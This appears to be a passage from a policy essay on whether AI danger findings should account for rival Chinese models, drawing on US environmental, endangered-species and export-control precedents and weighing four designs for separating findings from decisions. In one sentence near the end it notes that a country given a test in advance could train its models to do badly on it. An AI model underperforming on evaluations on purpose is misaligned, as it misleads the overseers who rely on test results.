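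| What the technique opened | Rival-blind finding, fixed baseline | Rival-aware finding, best available model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ability in Amazon's report | Depends on where the threshold lies | Not crossed, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| The full abilities of Mythos 5 | Crossed, if those abilities exceed the threshold | Probably also crossed, since no public Chinese model is known to have matched them |

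China's progress could have changed the finding only in the first row. Even there, an evaluator who counted American models but ignored Chinese ones would have reached the same result as one who counted both.

The first row also raises a problem for the rival-blind evaluator. If the threshold were low enough for the ability in Amazon's report to cross it, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and even Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 might cross it too. Anthropic warned that applying such a standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The evaluator therefore has reason to set the threshold higher or restrict every model that crosses it, but doesn't have to subtract one model's risk from another's.

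Because the government applied no published threshold, the case can't show which kind of evaluator officials relied on, or whether they would have decided differently if Kimi K2.7 had not existed. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could publish technical parameters for the models that concern it, so that developers would know what level of capability triggers controls. In July, Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not mean "more national security", though he expected further rules on releases. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Without published parameters, a company facing such limits cannot know whether pointing to an equivalent Chinese model would help its case.

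## Findings kept apart from competition in other areas of law

In the Fable 5 dispute, nobody outside the government could tell whether an equivalent Chinese model would have made a difference. Older areas of American law have written rules on similar questions. Regulators must ignore the cost of protection when they set air-quality limits or list endangered species, and officials weigh it later. Climate law seemed to follow a similar pattern until 2026. Under export-control law, by contrast, a comparable foreign product can be a reason to lift a restriction.

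### Assessing a risk and managing it

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave the reasons for such a separation in its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. In the report, risk assessment means estimating the harm a hazard could do, and risk management means choosing a response based on that estimate, cost, technical feasibility and politics. The report followed years of disputes over chemicals suspected of causing cancer, in which critics accused agencies of adjusting the science to suit their policies.

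The report divides assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of it people encounter. They then combine the answers into an estimate of risk. An AI evaluator might ask whether a model can help with an attack, how much it helps, and how many attackers would gain something they could not get elsewhere. A rival's model mainly affects the answer to the last question.

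The council accepted that assessment involves some policy decisions. Toxicologists often have to assume that tumours in mice predict tumours in people, and choosing the more cautious assumption is partly a policy decision. The council therefore recommended that agencies write down in advance how they would fill such gaps. The same approach would help in the earlier example, in which somewhere between 18% and 24% of novices succeeded with the rival's model. With a rule fixed beforehand, the evaluator would know which figure to use, regardless of the result officials wanted.

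The council advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation because it thought assessors needed regular contact with the regulators who would use their work. Even so, people sometimes cite the report as a case for independent assessment bodies.

### Air quality and the cost of compliance

The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles, and trucking companies, other businesses and three states challenged them. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits.

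The challengers argued that cost was itself a health risk, because strict limits could close whole industries and poverty makes workers and their families ill. Jay Clayton's claim that falling behind China is a risk has the same structure. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that the economic harm could be real but found that Congress had provided for it in other parts of the Act. He also thought that cost affected health only indirectly and could easily cancel out what the evidence on direct health effects showed. He reasoned that Congress would have mentioned cost if it had wanted EPA to consider it.

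Regulators and Congress can consider cost after EPA has set the limit. States decide which sources of pollution must cut their emissions and by how much, and they can choose the cheapest methods. EPA can move some deadlines to as late as ten years after it designates an area as not meeting the limit, and a company that struggles to comply can ask its state for an exemption. Congress can also intervene, as it did in 1981 when it gave steelmakers up to three more years to comply.

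Under section 179B of the Act, which Congress added in 1990, a state that would have met a limit if not for emissions from abroad can escape some of the penalties for missing it. The limit stays the same, and so does the official record that the state's air exceeds it.

Justice Stephen Breyer reached the same result as Scalia for different reasons. He thought regulators should usually be free to weigh all the harms a rule might cause, and that courts should read a statute that doesn't address the question as allowing this. But the history of this Act persuaded him that Congress had wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology. In 1970, opponents of a 90% cut in car emissions warned that it could destroy the industry, but catalytic converters then made large cuts possible without such a disaster. Breyer added that estimating the cost of technology not yet invented can lead to long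 and perhaps unresolvable arguments. Estimating what a Chinese laboratory will release next year can lead to the same kind of argument.

Breyer also argued that EPA may compare health risks. Ozone near the ground harms the lungs but may block some of the radiation that causes skin cancer, and EPA can take both effects into account. Similarly, an AI evaluator could consider that a model helps both attackers break into software and defenders repair it. Losing a national lead, however, is more like the cost of compliance.

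*Whitman* supports keeping the strategic argument out of a finding more clearly than it supports keeping the substitution argument out. An attacker's access to a Chinese model affects how much harm a restriction would prevent, so it isn't a cost of compliance in the sense that a closed factory is.

The ruling still leaves EPA's limits partly a matter of judgement. Ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so EPA has to judge how much risk is tolerable, and the Court allowed it to do so. Setting an AI threshold involves the same kind of judgement, and a rule against considering rivals' progress would exclude only that one consideration.

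Some of the challengers suspected that EPA was secretly considering costs. Scalia replied in a footnote that if anyone could prove it, a court could strike the limits down. This protects against a hidden influence, but only when a statute forbids the influence, a written record exists and a court can hear the case. A company that applies its own voluntary framework faces none of these unless a law such as California's adds them.

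More than two decades later, opponents of strict limits are still trying to bring feasibility into the standard. In *Amicus Brief*, written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Shapiro and Burrus urged the Supreme Court to review EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles. They complained, among other things, that EPA ignored whether places affected by wildfire smoke and road dust could meet the limit.

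### Endangered species and the power to exempt

Under the Endangered Species Act, the government must decide whether to list a species as endangered or threatened "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". "Commercial" means data on trade in the species, not the costs of protecting it. Congress added "solely" in 1982 to keep economic considerations out of these decisions.

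The same provision requires officials to consider what foreign nations are doing to protect the species. A hunting ban in another country, for example, may make the species safer, which is relevant to whether it is endangered. Officials can therefore use foreign conduct as evidence about the hazard, but they cannot consider the economic consequences of a listing. A similar AI rule could let an evaluator count evidence that attackers have switched to a foreign model, but not the fear that a halt would help China. Such a rule would be slightly looser than one requiring a rival-blind finding.

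Officials weigh other considerations after the government has listed a species. When they designate habitat for special protection, they must consider the economic and national security effects. Federal agencies must consult wildlife experts before they approve a project that may harm a listed species. If the experts conclude that the project would threaten the species' survival, a committee of senior officials can still exempt it. Congress created this committee in 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter.

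According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), before granting an exemption the committee must usually find that the project has no reasonable alternative that would avoid the harm, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a region or the whole nation. The applicant must also have followed the process in good faith and must carry out measures that reduce the harm.

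The committee has voted on only four projects.

| Year | Project | Main species | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused, but Congress exempted the dam later that year |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted with conditions |
| 1992 | Federal timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 of 44 sales, though the agency later withdrew its request |
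| 2026 | Oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale | Granted on national security grounds |

The 2026 exemption was the first to rely on a separate clause, under which the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, sent such a finding on March 13, and the committee unanimously approved the exemption on March 31. The committee concluded in its order (Federal Register, *Endangered Species Committee*, 2026) that the usual conditions do not apply once the Secretary has made this finding. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the law still requires the full process.

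Hegseth's reasons resemble the strategic argument about AI. He said that lawsuits over endangered species threatened oil production, and that lost production would disrupt the armed forces and benefit adversaries such as Iran and Russia. *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes him telling the committee, "We cannot allow our own rules to weaken our standing." *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program) notes that his determination focused on the lawsuits.

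The committee granted the exemption without anyone having to change the official assessment of the danger. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service had found that drilling without precautions could jeopardise the survival of Rice's whale, and had estimated that only 51 remained. Anyone can therefore see what risk the committee accepted and whose judgement it relied on. That would have been impossible if Hegseth's concerns had gone into the whale assessment itself.

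But the exemption weakened outside scrutiny of the assessment. An overridden finding can stay on the public record after people have lost the means to correct it. Environmental groups had sued over the 2025 opinion, but in June 2026 a federal court in Maryland dismissed their case as moot because the exemption had removed the requirements at stake, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*.

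The exemption has also been hard to challenge. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (December 1, 2026) reports that a district court in Washington dismissed three lawsuits because only appeals courts can review such exemptions. Environmental groups had withdrawn their petitions from an appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, though they could still appeal the Washington ruling. The Fifth Circuit scheduled a hearing for January 6, 2027 in a case brought by oil and gas interests, which will consider whether the committee can require protective measures as a condition of an exemption, not whether Hegseth's security finding was sound.

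For AI, the useful part of this system is that officials can overrule a finding without rewriting it. The security clause is a poor model as it stands, because it doesn't define national security or require the committee to test the Secretary's reasons. The 2026 exemption also covers a whole programme, including new leases issued through 2029, and is permanent unless certain conditions arise. Officials made little use of the committee for decades, but they already cite China in arguments about AI policy as a whole, and they could use a clause this broad to exempt every American model at once.

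### Climate change and emissions in other countries

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the closest American precedent for a dispute about rivals, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited what other countries were doing. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles if, in its judgement, their emissions "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that may endanger health or welfare. In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, so Massachusetts and others sued.

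EPA first used other countries' emissions to argue that Massachusetts had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. To have standing, the state had to show that a ruling in its favour could reduce its injury, the loss of coastline to rising seas. EPA argued that growing emissions in developing countries, particularly China and India, would probably cancel out any American reduction. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that even a small step towards solving a large problem counts, and that cutting American emissions would slow the global increase "no matter what happens elsewhere". American transport alone produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that increases elsewhere would probably overwhelm any reduction from the standards.

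Stevens's reasoning depends on emissions adding up. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Ohio warms the planet by about the same amount whether or not a power station in China emits another. The risks of losing control of AI systems add up in a similar way. Misuse is different because an attacker may use one model instead of another, whereas emissions from an American car don't replace those from a Chinese factory. The ruling on standing is therefore an answer to the substitution argument only for risks that add up.

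EPA also cited developing countries as a reason not to judge the danger. It argued that regulating vehicles might make it harder for the president to persuade those countries to cut their emissions. The Court held that such reasons had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, and so could not justify a refusal to decide. EPA could decline to make the judgement if the science was too uncertain, but it would have to say so.

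This is close to a rule that an evaluator must assess the danger of a model before anyone considers the race with China. The Court expressly left open whether policy concerns could influence EPA's response if the agency did find a danger. Its reasoning also depended on the words of the Clean Air Act, and no federal statute yet puts the same duty on CAISI.

In December 2009, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for vehicle emission standards under three presidents.

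### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On February 12, 2026, the Trump administration withdrew the 2009 endangerment finding through EPA's *Final Rule* (2026). It also repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards that depended on the finding, which covered vehicles and engines from model year 2012 onward, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*. EPA's main argument was that the Clean Air Act does not authorise vehicle standards intended to address global climate change, as Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains. EPA relied partly on recent Supreme Court decisions that limit agencies' powers.

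EPA also argued that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile" because it would have little effect on the climate. This claim about marginal effect resembles Anthropic's old reasoning that its own contribution to a risk would be small if a competitor had already created it. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who worked in the Obama White House, says the administration is largely repeating arguments that lost in 2007 (Nilsen, 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). In 2007, however, the Court used the effect of American standards to decide whether Massachusetts could sue, whereas the new case concerns whether EPA may withdraw a finding and on what grounds.

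The futility argument also led to a dispute over how EPA calculated the effect. States, cities and environmental groups complained in a July 2026 court filing that EPA had changed its analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using methods and data it had not previously disclosed. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the filing at length but dismisses the complaint as trivial and accuses the challengers of stalling. Whoever is right, the public could not comment on an analysis it had not seen. An AI company or agency that relied on a small marginal effect would invite the same objection if it kept its calculations private.

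Seventeen health and environmental organisations filed the first challenge to the repeal on February 18, 2026, and a coalition including 24 states followed in March. Both cases are in the federal appeals court in Washington. Young people also challenged the repeal and asked the court to suspend it while their case continued. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a panel refused on October 5. The panel left the repeal in force without deciding whether it is lawful. A lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice told Nilsen in February that the litigation would take a few years. It may end at the Supreme Court, where three of the four dissenters from 2007 still sit but no one from the majority does.

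Officials who wanted more drilling could use a committee's exemption, so they didn't need to dispute the science on Rice's whale. The endangerment finding was the legal foundation for the vehicle standards, and the Clean Air Act had no similar committee that could waive those standards in the national interest. Opponents of the standards therefore had a strong reason to attack the finding itself. The whale and climate cases can't prove a general rule, but they give some reason to think that a lawful way to overrule a finding can help protect it.

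### Foreign availability in export controls

Export controls raise a different question because they are meant to keep sensitive machines from particular buyers. If those buyers can get an equally good machine from a foreign company, requiring a licence to sell it abroad costs American exporters sales and achieves little. The rules on foreign availability allow the government to lift a control in that situation.

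The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists four tests for foreign availability. The foreign item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. A single foreign prototype would therefore not be enough, and neither would a large supply of inferior goods. An item doesn't ordinarily count as available to most countries if buyers can get it only under a comparable licence from another government.

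These tests would sort Chinese AI models quite differently according to how their developers release them.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | Yes, once the weights are public | Only while the developer and its government allow foreign users |
| From outside the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient quantity | Copies are nearly free, but users need chips | Depends on how many users the developer can serve |
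| Comparable quality | Evaluators can test it directly | Evaluators have less access |

A secret military model would fail the first test, and so would a model that a company expects to finish next year. The second test would have changed the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic reported that eight models could exploit the same flaw as Fable 5, but seven were American. Only Kimi K2.7 would have met the foreign-availability rules' test of foreign origin, whether or not those rules applied to Lutnick's order.

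Even this part of the law separates the evidence from the decision. The current regulations, published online in the eCFR, require BIS to recommend a determination that foreign availability does or does not exist, "whichever the evidence supports". The Secretary of Commerce then makes the determination. If foreign availability exists, the Secretary normally lifts the control or approves the licence, but the president can refuse on national security grounds.

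This national security override is narrower than the clause Hegseth used. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allows the head of any agency to recommend that the president keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability. Under the 1979 law behind these rules, the president then had to negotiate with the foreign supplier's government to end the supply. He had six months, which he could extend another twelve. If negotiations failed, the licence requirement ended. Congress replaced that law in 2018, though the regulations remain.

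The time limit forces officials to do something about the foreign source instead of keeping an ineffective control forever. It would work badly for an open-weight model, because no agreement with Beijing could recall copies people had already downloaded. It might work better for a closed model whose developer could exclude foreign customers.

### The encryption dispute

In the 1990s American software companies made the foreign-availability argument about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found the right one in three and a half hours using a network of ordinary workstations.

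Companies complained that foreign customers could buy better encryption elsewhere. Researchers at George Washington University later gave this some support when they counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Roughly four-fifths had not been shown to use strong methods, so the total overstated the number of good substitutes. An official who lists Chinese AI models without testing them could make the same mistake.

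By then President Bill Clinton had suspended the foreign-availability test for encryption in a November 1996 executive order, which also moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control. He reasoned that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not argue about the availability of those products in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still choose to consider foreign products.

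In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Foreign competition was one reason for the change, but companies had also lobbied Congress, online commerce needed secure connections, and courts were considering whether the controls violated free speech. So the outcome doesn't show that the foreign-availability argument was enough by itself.

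The dispute over encryption export controls is a useful comparison because encryption, like advanced AI, could protect American companies and also help the country's adversaries. But the controls covered only exports, so Americans could use strong encryption at home throughout. The government relaxed the controls without any official having to certify that encryption was harmless to intelligence agencies. Similarly, a comparable foreign AI model could justify lifting an export licence requirement, as the AI Diffusion Rule assumed, without affecting a finding about how dangerous the American model would be at home.

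### Strategic assets and findings that age

None of these precedents fits AI completely. Having less ozone or fewer leases in a whale's habitat does not directly weaken a country against its rivals. Withholding an AI model that could find flaws in an adversary's networks or repair the country's own networks might. Officials will therefore be under more pressure to overrule an AI finding than most environmental findings, and judges may be more reluctant to question their reasons. This is a good argument for giving officials a clear power to overrule a finding, but a weaker one for changing the finding itself, because officials who want to use a powerful model for defence also need to know what else it can do.

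The other large difference is time. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air-quality limits every five years, and the endangerment finding lasted more than 16 years. The Supreme Court decided *Whitman* more than three and a half years after EPA issued the limits in dispute. AI companies release new models every few months, so several generations could come out during a lawsuit of that length.

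A rival's progress doesn't make a finding with a fixed baseline obsolete, but other changes can. Someone may discover a new way past the model's safeguards, better software tools may make the model more capable, or defenders may repair the flaws it could exploit. Any of these could make a finding wrong within months, so an AI evaluator would have to repeat its tests far more often than the EPA reviews a pollutant.

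The National Research Council returned to the separation of assessment and management in a 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*. It kept the distinction and warned that managers must not steer assessors towards a preferred answer. But it also found that some EPA assessments had taken more than a decade, and that even careful assessments could be of little use if they did not help officials choose among their options. It recommended that officials and assessors discuss those options before the technical work begins.

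For an AI model, the options might be open release, release to vetted partners, or a two-month delay. An evaluator who knew these options could test the model with and without each option's safeguards and report the danger in each case. An evaluator who had no contact with officials might spend six months perfecting an estimate for a version nobody planned to release. By then a comparable open-weight model might be available from China, and officials would have fewer ways to reduce the risk.

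## Ways to divide the finding from the decision

Evaluators who discuss the options with officials in advance still need rules about the stage at which China's progress may be considered. A government could exclude rivals' progress from both the finding and the decision, or from the finding only. It could also publish the assessment of the danger alongside the comparison with rivals, or agree on a threshold with the rival.

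### One case under four designs

Suppose an American developer wants to offer a new closed model to the public. Evaluators ask people with basic security training to break into a simulated company network, and record 100 attempts with each set of tools. The attempts succeed 12 times with the tools of 2023, 42 times with a Chinese open-weight model, and 45 times with the American model, which runs with the safeguards its developer plans to use. The policy sets the threshold 20 percentage points above the 2023 result, at 32%. The American model has crossed the threshold, and the Chinese model scored three points lower than the American one.

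| Design | Who writes what | Who decides | What the public sees | What happens to the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind at every step | An evaluator reports 45% against a threshold of 32% | A regulator who may not consider rivals | The finding and the restriction | The developer withholds it until better safeguards bring the result below 32% |
| Blind finding, open decision | The evaluator writes the same report, and security staff write a memo on the Chinese model | A named official who may override the finding | The finding, and any override with its reasons | Vetted defenders get it, and the public does too if the official signs an override |
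| Side-by-side figures | One evaluator reports 45%, 42% and 12% | Officials, with no rule about which comparison counts | All three figures | It depends on whether officials focus on the 33-point gain or the 3-point one |
| Joint threshold | Each country tests its own models, and the other repeats some of the tests | Both governments, when they sign the agreement | A finding in a shared format | The developer withholds it until its safeguards work |

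### Blind at every step

In a fully blind system, nobody gains by exaggerating China's progress, because no official is allowed to act on it. But the regulator in this case would have to hold back the American model while anyone could download a Chinese one that helps attackers almost as much. Officials who found that absurd would have no lawful way to make an exception, so they might ignore the rule or abolish it.

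Anthropic's first policy came close to this design, but the company added a competitor clause after 13 months and later dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. A law would be harder to drop than a voluntary policy, but the repeal of the endangerment finding suggests that a government may attack a finding it cannot waive. Abolishing the system would do more damage than granting one exception, because it would end testing of all later models. A fully blind system therefore seems workable only for thresholds so high that officials would rarely want to release a model that crossed them.

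### A blind finding and an open decision

If the finding is blind but the decision is not, officials can release the American model without disputing that it is dangerous. This also leaves the trade-off to people who answer to the public. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, accepts that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures".

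The security staff's memo could follow three steps that Williams and colleagues set out for companies that compare themselves with a competitor. The staff would have to establish that the Chinese model has crossed the threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that releasing the American model would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The 42% result shows that the Chinese model has crossed the threshold, and its safeguards offer little protection because users can remove them. The effect on total risk is much harder to establish because it depends on how many attackers would switch models and whether they would gain by using both. The staff could truthfully say that a comparable model is already available, but probably not that the release would add no meaningful risk.

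The main weakness of this design is that overrides could become routine. Because Chinese models usually trail American ones by only a few months, an official could give nearly the same reason for an override at every American release. The evaluator would keep finding that models had crossed the threshold, but the findings would no longer affect what happened to the models.

### Keeping an override exceptional

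Some protections against this come from company policies. One is to fix the date of the baseline, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their thresholds for biological and chemical risk. The threshold in the example then stays at 32% however good the next Chinese model is, and officials can see how far each override departs from it.

OpenAI's clause also requires safeguards stricter than the other developer's. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly promised "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer". The requirement would do little in this case, because almost any safeguard is stricter than one that users can remove. That weakness may be a reason to add an absolute ceiling, such as no public release above 50% even under an override, though officials would have to choose the number.

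Developers may have their own reasons not to use an override. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies known for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and staff, and that lowering safeguards could provoke a public backlash. An override should therefore permit a release without requiring it.

CAISI already applies the same tests to domestic and foreign models when it compares them. If evaluators gave the American model better tools and more helpful instructions, they could create or reverse a three-point gap without noticing. Using the same tests also means the evaluators report that the Chinese model is over the threshold. An official who cites that model as a reason to release the American one would then have to acknowledge that a dangerous model is already in circulation, which is also a reason to warn hospitals and power companies.

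The Fable 5 dispute, in which officials gave many of their reasons anonymously, suggests that a named official should sign any override. The official should state whether the reason is that the Chinese model makes the American one less dangerous or that holding back would do too much harm, and give the evidence for it. A signed statement would expose some contradictions. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says the American lead is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". An official in the same administration who justified an override by saying that China had nearly caught up would have to explain the difference.

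An override might expire after 90 days unless the official signs a new one based on new tests, because comparisons age quickly, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed. This can work for a closed model, whose developer can restrict access again, though customers who depend on it would press for renewal. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so an override that allows its release is permanent, and the official should have to meet a higher standard of proof.

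Officials also need options short of a halt, so that they don't have to either override the finding or lose the model. One is to limit access to vetted defenders, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried. Here, defenders might use the American model for 60 days to find and repair flaws in common business software. The evaluators would then update the simulated network and repeat the test. If fewer attacks succeeded, the measured danger would have fallen without anyone subtracting the danger the Chinese model already poses. This depends on careful vetting, and a bank would probably get access long before a small hospital did.

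### Whether an evaluator can stay blind

An evaluator who reads the news knows roughly how good Chinese models are and, in the design with an open decision, also knows that officials will take them into account. The evaluator might therefore understate a danger to avoid a conflict that officials are bound to win, or overstate it to make an override harder to justify.

Evaluators can't forget what they know about China, but rules set in advance can limit how they use that knowledge. The result of 45% leaves little room for dispute. But if the American model had succeeded 34 times, it would have beaten the 2023 tools by 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33, so the true gain could easily be on either side of the 20-point threshold. A rule written before the test could specify that in such a case the central estimate decides, or that the evaluator must run more attempts.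 Graders could also score records of the attempts without being told which model the attacker had used, although a model's style might reveal it.

The evaluator's instructions should also define risk narrowly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that two international standards define it differently. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so if staying ahead of China is a national objective, losing the lead counts as a risk. An evaluator using that definition could bring the strategic argument into a finding without breaking any rule. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Ziosi and colleagues mainly rely on for frontier AI, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and a lost lead is not in itself such a harm.

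Separate staff would help, mainly by controlling who sees what and when. One team could write the test, a second could run it on the American model, and a third could run it on the Chinese one. The second team would sign and date its finding before reading anything about the Chinese result. Sharing a test keeps the results comparable, which they might not be if each team designed its own. But all the teams might still report to the same director, whose budget depends on the officials making the decision. CAISI assesses both American and foreign models, and it belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5. Dividing its staff would do more to protect the drafting of a finding than to protect the institution.

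Outside auditors are another kind of separate staff. The White House announced in December that the six companies in its AI accord had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, and had committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor hired by Anthropic or OpenAI would be independent of the testing team but not of the company, and would still need to be told to disregard rivals' progress.

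### Side-by-side figures

Publishing every figure lets officials compare results obtained under the same conditions instead of relying on a rival's advertising. Anthropic's 2026 policy already moves in this direction by requiring the company to report absolute risk even when it argues that its own contribution is small.

The comparison with rivals can be useful if someone also controls the total risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of biosecurity research, where regulators may consider the added risk fairly low if one more laboratory works with a virus that others already study. But all such laboratories must follow strict rules, and no comparable regulator supervises AI developers in both the United States and China.

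Side-by-side figures also let readers quote whichever one suits them. A company that wants to release its model will say that it adds three points, and a headline may leave out the other 30. In this case the quoted figure would also be the less reliable one. If the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two models is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 14 percentage points

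The American model could therefore be anywhere from about 11 points worse than the Chinese one to 17 points better. Narrowing the margin of error to three points would take about 2,100 attempts with each model. The American model's advantage over the 2023 tools is 33 points, give or take 12, so even the low end of about 21 is above the threshold. A hundred attempts are enough to show that the American model has crossed the threshold, but far too few to show which of the two models is better.

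The evaluator could make selective quotation harder by stating the finding in a single sentence that compares 45% with the 32% threshold, and putting the Chinese result in a separate table with its margin of error. It could also report both models' results without calculating the difference. Readers could still work out the three-point gap, but the evaluator would not have published that figure.

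### A threshold that both countries apply

If the United States and China both adopted the 32% threshold, neither could use the other's progress to raise it. They would agree on the test, the baseline date and the required safeguards before either knew which models would exceed the threshold. In this case, both models would exceed it. The American developer would have to improve its safeguards, and China would have to keep its next model's weights private if that model also exceeded the threshold. The agreement would not affect weights already online, so the earlier the two countries signed it, the better it would protect the public.

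Verification would be easiest for open-weight models. If China released one that broke the agreement, American evaluators could download it and discover the breach within days, though they could not undo the release. For closed models, each country would have to give the other's testers access, including to versions with the safeguards switched off. Companies have some precedent for this in an evaluation exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, which Williams and colleagues cite. Governments would be more reluctant, partly because a realistic cyber test contains working methods of attack. A country that received the test in advance could also train its models to do badly on it.

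Neither country could verify that the other had no stronger model inside a laboratory or ministry. An agreement limited to public releases would be easier to verify, because a release is hard to hide. But it would not cover secret models, which are what officials who make the strategic argument worry about most.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have announced nothing close to a joint threshold. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could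 help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, but it would operate after something had gone wrong. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said its value depends on how the text defines an incident and who sits at each end.

In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, made a proposal more directly relevant to thresholds. It suggested that the next session discuss common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, beginning with what counts as a "major risk" and as a serious loss of control. It argued that the countries cannot coordinate anything further until they agree on those definitions. The proposal was not an announced Chinese position.

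Bessent came closest to discussing shared tests in November, when he said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported. Exchanging practices could help the two countries design similar tests, but it would not commit either country to a common test or to any response when a model crossed a threshold.

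Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced on his return that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not explain what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China lead.

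Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A joint threshold would need a written text and a way to check compliance. Bessent also made clear that the race would continue. He described the American laboratories' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

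UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next session for November 27. Shortly before it, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear what, if anything, the session produced, and the earlier announcements contain no shared test, threshold or definition of a dangerous capability. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two countries could still start with something smaller, such as each running the same published test on open-weight models that both can already download.
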